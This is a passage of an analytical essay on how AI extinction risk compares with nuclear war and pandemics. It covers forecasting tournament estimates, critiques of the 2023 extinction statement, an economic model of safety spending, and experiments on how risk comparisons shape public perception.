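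Past nuclear attacks and pandemics are also limited as evidence about extinction, because none has come close to wiping out humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast global disasters and tried to change each other's minds. According to the institute, most of those who looked for a historical rate of nuclear catastrophe settled on zero, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than the tenth of the world's population that would count as a catastrophe.

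Forecasters who predict extinction from nuclear war have to rely on untested models of nuclear winter. Some participants noted that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control. Others pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare people on remote islands. Forecasters raised a similar doubt about AI, arguing that it would have little reason to use resources to hunt down people in remote places. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 10 of 161 forecasters put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did so for AI.

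History offers partial evidence about the older dangers of nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasters could study near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, though they disagreed about how close each had come to war. They had more evidence about disease. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that teams most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing over 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. That rate implies a 20 to 24 percent chance of such a pandemic by 2100, but most forecasters lowered this estimate because medicine has improved.

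There is no such calculation for AI. This part of the objection is sound, because a reader who takes nuclear war seriously because of Hiroshima may take AI just as seriously without a similar reason. The signatories could have supplied a reason by explaining how AI would kill people, but they had limited themselves to one sentence and offered their reputations instead.

### Urgency and attention

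Other critics accept that the danger may be real but dispute its place on the list. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a response published the day the statement appeared, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which the statement leaves out, had very likely begun.

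Lazar and colleagues then argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger is further off, as they thought most signatories believed, they argued that harms AI is already causing should come first.

Hendrycks had partly answered this in the press release. He said that dealing with present harms was crucial, but that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. His reply is a good one if making AI safe takes a long time. If dangerous AI is ten years away and making it safe takes fifteen, work that starts today will finish five years late.

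The other half of the dilemma has become more pressing since 2023. Evan Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covers the next decade, and Paul Christiano has spoken of what could happen within a year. Insiders who give such short timeframes cannot say that the danger is far off, so they have to explain why their companies carry on. They usually say that a rival would build something worse.

Ng was concerned that regulators working to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons would have less time for data privacy and competition law. He said that no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing AI to launch them, and that technology companies would find privacy and competition laws less convenient. Shendruk makes a similar complaint and points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did.

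The incidents are evidence that present harms exist. Showing that warnings about extinction distract from those harms would require evidence that regulators or newspapers did less about them after the warnings, and neither Ng nor Shendruk presents any. The warnings could also have the opposite effect, if a frightened public demanded more regulation of every kind.

Lazar and colleagues also distrusted the signatories' motives. They compared the industry's leaders to people who want to profit from bringing fire and "be trusted as the firefighters," and thought the regulations these leaders proposed would strengthen their own companies. This suspicion applies better to Altman than to Hinton, who had just left Google, or to a retired disarmament official.

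The two camps were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and prepare society for new ones, and they agreed that extreme risks should be discussed. They also thought that malicious or reckless people using AI would be dangerous well before any AI acted on its own, which is much the same as Hendrycks's worry about bioweapons.

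### A risk ladder for extinction

The signatories did not say how the three dangers compare in size, but others have tried. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated each in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and from 89 superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events, mostly no more than two years ahead.

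The estimates are for different outcomes. Ord's are for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which includes extinction but also, for example, a collapse from which civilization never recovers. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. These are the figures from Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute and Williams, with medians for the tournament:

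| Danger | Ord: lost potential by 2120 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 1% |

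Every group asked ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at nearly twice the risk from AI. A nuclear war could easily kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, whereas an AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity might go on to kill everyone else. Superforecasters thought that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

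The sources also rank the risks below AI differently. Ord and the specialists thought engineered pathogens were more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity, while superforecasters thought they were less likely. The gaps between the risks vary even more. AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war by Ord's estimates, but only about five times as dangerous by either group's extinction forecasts. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks, but they agree only loosely, in that both put AI well above nuclear war.

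The ranking also depends on the deadline. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2030 at 0.001 percent, ten times the risk from AI. They thought nuclear war was 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by then. Nuclear warheads already exist, while most of the danger they saw in AI came from systems that nobody had yet built. Someone planning for the next century could therefore use the same forecasts to rank the two dangers in the opposite order from someone planning for the next election.

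The specialists' columns need care because they combine three groups, each rating its own subject. The forecasts of extinction come from 29 specialists in AI, 13 in nuclear weapons and 7 in biological risks. People may choose a field because its dangers worry them, or start to worry after years of studying them. The nuclear specialists put extinction by nuclear war at 0.55 percent, nearly three times the figure from experts in other fields. When Williams treats all the experts as one group, biological risk falls to the bottom of the ranking.

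The experts also weren't representative of their professions. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the finding that about 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Concern about extinction from AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

The organizers could not reward people for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to receive the money, so they paid participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth of AI specialists, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI specialists overall. But that top fifth was only five people, and people who are good at predicting others' answers may not be much better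 at predicting the future.

### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of its shorter-term questions about AI have since been settled. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, and specialists 24.6 percent. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially the superforecasters. The superforecasters' low estimates of the danger therefore deserve less weight, because many depended on powerful AI arriving late. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent.

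*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. The institute then brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Ezra Karger, who ran the research, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the two groups still hardly changed their estimates after 50 to 100 hours of work each.

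The worried group and the sceptics disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of outcomes, including AI killing half of humanity, at 40 percent over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the sceptics expected the danger to develop slowly after that.

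Newer forecasts are hard to compare directly with the tournament's. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as at least 10 million deaths. The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 80 times as high. Putting the two forecasts in one table would make nuclear war look more dangerous only because the newer threshold is lower.

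### What the public's answers can show

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety supported the statement with a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. This is evidence of worry, but not of how people would rank AI against other risks. Someone could believe that AI threatens humanity's future and still rank it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

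Asking people for probabilities does not reliably solve this problem. The institute surveyed 478 members of the public alongside its tournament, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear war before 2100 was 2 percent, 27 times the superforecasters' figure. But when the institute asked the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of roughly a million. People answering in percentages may regard 1 percent as the smallest sensible answer.

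A poll that asks people to rank dangers avoids that problem because nobody has to give a number. But respondents must put something last, even if they find everything on the list terrifying.

### Where the money should go

The priority a risk deserves depends on what more effort would achieve as well as on the size of the risk. The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Both specialists and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because they believed other people were neglecting AI.

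The organizers also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. This supports the signatories' claim better than any of the probabilities do, because people who put the chance of extinction from AI at well under 1 percent still wanted to treat it as a priority alongside nuclear war.

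Charles Jones, who had asked how much extinction risk wealth would justify, has also used a pandemic as a comparison to work out how much to spend on reducing that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP by limiting the spread of COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

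His basic calculation starts with the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over the next 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore assumes that some of the risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and that each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. If the risk without any spending is *δ*<sub>0</sub>, the remaining risk after spending *x* is

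*δ*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *φ*) + *δ*<sub>0</sub>*φe*<sup>−*αx*</sup>,

where *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove and *α* is how effectively it does so. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, four times the share lost to COVID, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

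Jones does not know the true values, so he ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, with no weight on future generations. In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

How much to spend on reducing the risk from AI therefore depends on how high someone thinks that risk is. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.24 percent per decade. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03 percent by 2050 is far below that. The AI specialists' estimate of 1.1 percent by 2050, spread evenly, is about 0.4 percent per decade, which would justify spending nearly 6 percent of GDP a year.

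COVID is also an awkward guide to what people will pay. Nobody approved the 4 percent as a budget. Much of it was business lost because people stayed at home to avoid infection, and Jones says there is little reason to think the amount was right. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues used similar reasoning to calculate that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. Either the country did far too little about COVID or the method overestimates how much people value safety.

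In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones draws a more modest lesson, that "it's very easy to justify spending fairly large amounts" to prevent deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly more "incontrovertible" but notes that he does not say who would pay. AI differs from COVID here too, because a lockdown mainly protects a country's own citizens, while spending on AI safety protects other countries as well. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

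## Whether comparisons change what people think

Psychologists have tested risk comparisons in experiments since the 1980s, mostly for asbestos, radon and medicines. In many of these experiments, the comparison was meant to show people how tiny the risk was. More recently, a few researchers have tested warnings about AI, but none isolated the effect of a comparison.

### The asbestos jury

Slovic and colleagues recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in an imaginary trial. A company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a junior high school was accused of exposing students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All the jurors learned that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. They rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict.

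One group saw only that number. A second group also saw a table of other lifetime risks, in deaths per million people: 88,000 from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet drink containing saccharin, 41 from chest X-rays, 11 from eating peanut butter every day and 4 from living in a brick house. An expert for the company explained the table and said he would not be concerned about his own family attending the school. The third group got all of this, plus a reply from an expert for the school.

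| What the jurors had | Jurors | Mean perceived risk | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The number and the comparison table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The number, the table and the critic's reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison made the risk seem smaller and the company less guilty, and the reply cancelled almost all of the effect.

The critic first questioned the accuracy of the number, because it came from an average reading and asbestos levels could be much higher at times, such as during repairs. The critic then argued that a small risk is not automatically acceptable, since a safer material might do the same job and children have no say in what their school is built from. The critic conceded that the risk might be "very low" but still did not want to expose children to it.

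Most of this reply is about whether the risk is acceptable, and only the point about repairs is about its size. Yet the jurors' ratings of how high the risk was went all the way back up. The point about repairs may have been enough to do that, or jurors who called the risk high may have partly meant that nobody should have to put up with it. If the second explanation is right, someone who gives higher odds of AI extinction after hearing the plane question may likewise be objecting to the gamble rather than revising an estimate.

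The groups were small, so if the second group had convicted as often as the first, only six or seven more people would have voted guilty. The company's expert may also have persuaded some jurors by vouching for the school. After the first group had answered, Slovic and colleagues showed them the comparisons too. Twenty-one of the 30 then lowered their rating of the risk and none raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

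Branden Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and questions. The comparison and the reply had the same effects as before, but much weaker, and each changed only a minority of judgments. People's backgrounds and general beliefs about risk, such as how likely they thought cancer was after exposure to a carcinogen, mattered more. A juror who believes that a single asbestos fibre can kill will not be swayed much by a comparison with peanut butter, and someone who is sure that machines will never outsmart people has little reason to be swayed by a comparison with planes.

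Johnson also tried a version in which the company's expert raised and dismissed the likely criticisms in advance. This appeared to "inoculate" jurors, who were then less likely to change their minds when they read the critic's reply. Harari, Harris and Raskin used the same technique in their essay when they answered objections to the plane question.

### Why a tiny number can sound dangerous

The first group of jurors put a risk of 0.23 in a million close to the middle of the scale. The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains answers like this by arguing that some values are hard to judge in isolation, because people don't know what range is normal or what counts as a good or bad value. They then rely on whatever else they can judge easily.

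Hsee's best-known example is a pair of second-hand music dictionaries. One has 10,000 entries and looks like new, and the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When people saw only one dictionary, they offered more if it was the one in good condition, because a torn cover is obviously bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, because they could see that 10,000 was not many.

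In the asbestos trial, 0.23 in a million was hard for jurors to judge on its own, like the number of entries, while the words "asbestos", "school" and "death" were alarming and easy to judge, like the torn cover. The table let jurors judge the number too.

Research for the US Environmental Protection Agency supports this account. *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder* (Baker, 1995) describes a study that tested seven ways of presenting radon and asbestos levels to the public. The researchers concluded that without a risk ladder, people cannot tell which results are unusual, so they react as though any amount of the substance were a serious problem.

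Extinction odds are easier to judge than a risk of 0.23 in a million, since most people can tell that a 10 percent chance of death is bad. But they may not feel how bad it is, because forecasters, pollsters and shops use the same number for things that hardly matter. For example, a 10 percent chance of rain is a good forecast. The plane question applies the number to a crash, which on Hsee's account should make it easier to judge.

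### Road deaths and a vaccine

Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues tested comparisons on far more people in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*. In the summer of 2021, they described an imaginary new COVID-19 vaccine to 8,998 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, including its risk of causing serious blood clots. A third of the participants saw only that risk, a third also saw the risk of dying on the roads, and a third also saw the risk of dying of COVID-19. Half of all participants saw the words "very low risk" next to the number.

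Without a comparison, 65 percent said they would take the vaccine. The comparison with road deaths raised this by 2.4 percentage points. The comparison with COVID-19 deaths raised it by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the words "very low risk" raised it by 3.0 points, at least as much as either comparison. People who were given both the words and the road-death comparison were 6.1 points more likely to say they would take it than people who were given neither.

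Sudharsanan and colleagues had expected the comparison with COVID-19 deaths to work better than the one with road deaths. In the United States, COVID-19 killed 170 people per 100,000 in 2020 and road accidents killed 12, so the vaccine looked even safer when compared with the disease. They suggest that the road comparison worked better because people were more used to road deaths.

That may be right, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The two comparisons differed by only 1.6 points, and the margin of error on each was more than 2 points either way. The effect of the road comparison was borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 against the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value rose to 0.051 when the researchers did not adjust for age, sex, education and country.

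If the result holds, it is a problem for anyone who hopes comparisons will help people decide well. A person considering a vaccine needs to know the danger of going without it. COVID-19 deaths give a rough idea of that danger, but road deaths have nothing to do with the choice. Like road deaths, the plane question is familiar but leaves out the alternative. Everyone can imagine refusing to board, but the picture doesn't include what happens if nobody builds the AI. The situation of Nick Bostrom's heart patient is less familiar to most people, but the patient does have to weigh the operation against the disease.

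### Where a risk sits on a ladder

The designer of a risk ladder chooses where it starts and stops, and that choice affects how worried people are. In *High Risk or Low* (1994), Sandman, Weinstein and Miller asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine that their homes contained a particular level of radon or asbestos. Each read a brochure with a ladder that showed this level either a quarter or three-quarters of the way up. The danger was the same in both positions, but in two experiments people felt more threatened when their level was higher on the page. In one of the experiments, but not the other, the position also affected what they planned to do about it.

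Larger numbers alone did not have this effect. Sandman and colleagues told some people that the asbestos level was 15 fibres per litre and others that it was 450 fibres per cubic foot, which is roughly the same amount. The two groups responded alike.

Baker repeated the test with 78 US Air Force employees, using an invented hazard called fibronite to avoid people's existing fears of asbestos. Position on the ladder had the same effect. He also marked some ladders with an action standard, the level at which authorities recommend action. People whose own level was below the mark worried less than people whose ladder had no mark.

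A risk ladder for AI would be just as easy to skew. A 10 percent chance of extinction from AI would be at the top of a ladder that also listed asteroid strikes and plane crashes. Adding Russian roulette (one chance in six) and a coin flip would move AI down two rungs without changing any of the odds.

### Readers who struggle with numbers

Comparisons could be most useful to people who find numbers difficult. Peters writes in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* that such people base their decisions less on numbers and more on emotions, mood and trust in science, government and experts.

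In one experiment, 257 members of the public saw a low, medium or high radon risk on a risk ladder. Some ladders also showed the equivalent risk from smoking. With the smoking comparison, people could generally tell the three levels apart whether or not they were good with numbers. Without it, people who were bad with numbers did much worse than the others. This is better evidence for comparisons than the asbestos trial, because the comparison helped people understand a risk more accurately. In the asbestos trial, the comparison only moved people in the direction one side wanted.

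The plane question would probably fail this test. Most passengers would refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, but they would also refuse at 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The question can show people that 10 percent is too much, but it can't help them distinguish 10 percent from a risk a hundred times smaller.

Other researchers have used eye trackers to see how people read risk ladders. Keller (2011), in *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder*, found that the worse her 68 participants were with numbers, the longer they looked at the ladder. Hess, Visschers and colleagues (2011), in *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?*, studied 47 people, who looked mainly at the risk the graph was meant to explain and less at the reference risks. A spoken question about a plane at least avoids that problem, since the listener cannot skip the comparison.

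In June and July 2020, researchers at the University of Cambridge tested several kinds of context to work out how to tell people their risk of dying if they caught COVID-19. In one experiment, they gave people a series of risks and asked how high each one was. Some people saw only the numbers, while others also read a description of the person who faced the risk. For one group, the researchers deliberately mismatched the descriptions and the numbers. That group rated a 0.1 percent risk for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions as higher than a 20 percent risk for a healthy man of 30, even though the second risk was 200 times as large.

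Adding context to a visual scale had much less effect. When the scale also marked the risks for average people aged 50, 70 and 85, people saw the risk as slightly smaller but were no less worried. In a larger experiment with about 2,200 people, adding the risk of dying from flu did not significantly change how likely death seemed or how worried people were.

People interviewed by the Cambridge researchers said that other causes of death would be useful for comparison only if they resembled COVID-19, which meant flu but not accidents. If anything, the vaccine trial's results suggest the opposite, so people may not be good judges of which comparisons will influence them.

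The wording of the number may matter as much as the comparison. The Cambridge researchers asked people to rate risks on a slider from 0 to 100. For risks between 1 and 20 percent, people who saw them in the form "1 in X" gave ratings about 30 points higher than people who saw percentages, though part of this gap may have come from rating several risks in a row. Most well-known odds of extinction fall in that range, so "one in ten" might alarm people more than "10 percent" even without the airplane comparison.

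### Messages about AI

No experiment from 2023 to 2026 appears to have tested the plane question. Several experiments have tested other warnings about AI, and at least one of those warnings included a comparison with nuclear weapons.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans to read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One passage included the warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons." Afterwards, readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The researchers calculated that the answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not.

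It was unclear whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, although that is the danger behind the plane question. Everyone in the group read the whole packet, so the effect of the nuclear comparison alone is unknown. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so some of the change in those answers could have come from the questions.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some with human terms such as "think" and some without. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that people respond more to what a text claims than to its style. A risk comparison is partly a claim and partly a matter of style, so this result doesn't show whether one would change opinions.

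Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which 500 American and Dutch adults read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after an alarming video can guess how their answer is expected to change.

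AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the odds that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of ten arguments for the danger, and then estimated the odds again. A control group instead read that AI might contribute a lot to music production. In the main poll, 20 percent of participants raised their odds, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent did not change them. The arguments about danger raised the average by only about 1.3 percentage points.

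In the first, much smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their odds, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The counterarguments seem to have left people less worried than before they read anything, whereas the critic's reply in the asbestos trial only brought people back to where the first group had started.

The argument that experts are worried did worst, below even the passage about music. This seems to count against the engineers' version of the airplane argument, which depends on the authority of worried experts, but a reader who commented on the results suggested a simple explanation. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the experts' odds, while the participants' own answers averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, so many of them had just learned that the experts were less worried than they were.

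The same thing could happen with the plane question. If half of an audience already puts the risk at 11 percent or more, 10 percent is no worse than those people expected. The comparison would have to work by making them less willing to accept odds they already believe.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at what would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and messages about existential risk came last.

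The poll ranked themes, so it does not show how much a comparison adds to any of them. A message that came last out of six may also still have an effect. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did badly partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because nothing in their own lives resembles a takeover by AI. By contrast, they argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

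Comparisons could help if personal experience makes a risk easier to grasp, since most people have been on a plane and everyone has lived through a pandemic. But comparing AI to a plane crash could make things worse if people resist being reminded that they could die.

### Polls on the list of dangers

Pollsters have often used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. In a poll described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed.

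All three polls included pandemics and nuclear war in the sentence. To find out how the comparison affects answers, a pollster would have to give half the respondents a version that ends after "global priority."

Listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war could increase support for the statement by making AI sound as serious as they are. It could also reduce support by reminding people of things that worry them more. When Rethink Priorities analysed the reasons people gave for disagreeing, the most common was that other priorities mattered more. 36 percent mentioned this, often with climate change as the example. In another poll, which asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42 percent chose nuclear war, 8 percent a pandemic and 4 percent AI. Someone who chose nuclear war might well think the statement's comparison makes AI sound more dangerous than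 it is.

### From tiny risks to large ones

Some of these findings probably apply to alarming comparisons too. A risk near the top of a ladder should look worse whether the designer wants to calm people or frighten them. The radon studies also tested a danger that officials often wanted homeowners to take more seriously. Prior beliefs should also matter at least as much for AI as for asbestos, since people disagree more about what AI can do than about whether asbestos causes cancer.

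A good reply can probably weaken an alarming comparison too, but the critic of the plane question has fewer arguments than the critic in the asbestos trial. Both can point to benefits and alternatives, but only the asbestos critic can object that people did not choose the risk, because in the case of AI that point supports the warning.

The biggest difference is that the jurors had no strong reason to doubt the number. Slovic and colleagues told them that an authoritative source had determined the risk, and although the critic questioned the asbestos readings, nobody suggested that the figure was a guess. People disagree about the odds that AI will cause human extinction. Comparing those odds to a plane crash can help people understand what 10 percent would mean, but it gives them no reason to believe that 10 percent is right.

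A 10 percent chance that everyone dies also needs less explaining than the risk in the asbestos trial, because it already sounds terrible. Someone who hears it and isn't worried probably doubts the number or thinks nothing can be done, and the airplane comparison doesn't address either reason.

A reassuring comparison only has to stop people worrying, but an alarming one is usually meant to make them act. Sandman and colleagues found that people's fear was easier to change than what they planned to do, even among homeowners who could have fixed the problem themselves. People frightened by AI can't fix it themselves and can at most put pressure on a company or a government. In the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about existential risk were the least likely to make people want to do that.

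The plane question would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could tell one group that experts put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, tell a second group the same thing with the plane question added, and give a third group the plane question followed by a critic's reply. A fourth group could read about Bostrom's heart patient instead. Everyone would then say how likely they think extinction is and, separately, whether companies should be allowed to take the risk. The test would need many people. Sudharsanan and colleagues recruited about 9,000 to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points between groups, and the road comparison shifted responses by only half that.

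## When a comparison is taken as manipulation

On 23 November 1978, Lord Rothschild used the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture to recommend comparing unrelated risks, such as those of industry and everyday life. The BBC published a revised text as a 22-page booklet, *Risk*, and the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted the lecture the following May. *Nature* responded with an editorial, "Rothschild's numerate arrogance," that called such comparisons "the kindergarten of risk."

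The title accuses him of arrogance, not of getting his numbers wrong. According to Slovic and colleagues, he wanted comparisons to show which risks people could ignore, so people worried about a nearby factory could easily feel that a lord was using death rates to tell them they had no right to worry.

Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had got into similar trouble that spring. Dobell recounts in *Arithmetic of Risk* that the board published a report by Herbert Inhaber on the risks of producing energy and almost immediately faced heated controversy. It revised the report twice by the end of the year and never published a planned third revision. Inhaber met this reaction even though he was comparing different ways of producing energy, which is more relevant to a decision than comparing a factory with a cigarette.

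Critics also suspected that explaining a risk could become a substitute for reducing it. When about 500 people attended a national conference on risk communication in 1986, Ellen Silbergeld of the Environmental Defense Fund had mixed feelings about the turnout. According to the National Research Council, she called risk communication a "shield for inaction."

Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes eight stages that organizations go through as they learn to talk about risk. In the fourth, they believe they only have to show the public that it has accepted similar risks before. He writes that many communicators have found such comparisons "as unpopular in practice as they are disingenuous in principle," and that they can backfire even when the speaker is sincere, but he describes the evidence for this as anecdotal.

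### The five ranks

In *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of their 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic try to explain the resentment. They argue that people find a reassuring comparison misleading when the speaker seems to have decided for them that the risk is acceptable. People will learn from it more willingly, they say, if they believe the speaker accepts their right to take part in the decision and understands why they might decide on grounds other than the size of the risk.

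The manual sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, starting with those least likely to look like an attempt to settle the matter. These are examples from each rank, in which "air toxic X" stands for whatever the plant emits:

1. **Most acceptable:** the same risk at two times, a legal standard, or different estimates of the same risk. The company puts the risk at *x*, the government at *y* and an environmental group at *z*.
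2. **Less desirable:** acting and not acting, two solutions to the same problem, or the same risk in another place. The risk will be *x* if the plant buys new emission controls and *y* if it doesn't.
3. **Even less desirable:** an average day and the worst day, or one cause of a disease and all its causes. Air toxic X would raise the number of lung cancers in town from 500 a year to 500.15.
4. **Marginally acceptable:** risk and cost, risk and benefit, or two specific causes of the same disease. Air toxic X causes far less lung cancer than natural radon.
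5. **Rarely acceptable:** unrelated risks. Air toxic X is less dangerous than driving to this meeting.

A manager may still use a low-ranking comparison if nothing else will make the point, but should expect that it could backfire. Even comparing risk with benefit can go wrong. Neighbours may feel bribed when they hear how much tax the factory pays, or blackmailed when they hear how many jobs would be lost if it closed. The manual recommends explaining the benefits separately and letting people weigh them for themselves.

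Some unrelated risks are worse comparisons than others. Food additives and driving without a seat belt both have little to do with factory emissions, but the seat belt comparison offends people more because drivers choose and control that familiar risk. Peanut butter may be the worst comparison. It can contain a natural poison called aflatoxin, but hardly anyone thinks of it as dangerous, so a manager who mentions it to an audience of mothers is likely to sound patronizing and not be believed.

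Covello and his co-authors based the ranking on experience rather than experiments. The order seems plausible to anyone who has been told not to worry by a person with something to sell, but that isn't evidence that it's right.

### Two tests of the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four diverse groups to judge 14 statements from the manual, one for each kind of comparison. The statements were about a factory that used ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. People judged them as if advising a plant manager who was about to speak to a concerned community. Their judgments did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

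The comparison of unrelated risks, which the manual ranks last, did fairly well. This surprised Slovic and Covello, who co-wrote the manual. In their comment with Nancy Kraus, they conceded that criticism of such comparisons "may have been misplaced." But they pointed out that the imaginary community was calm, and predicted that people would like these comparisons less as the setting became more hostile.

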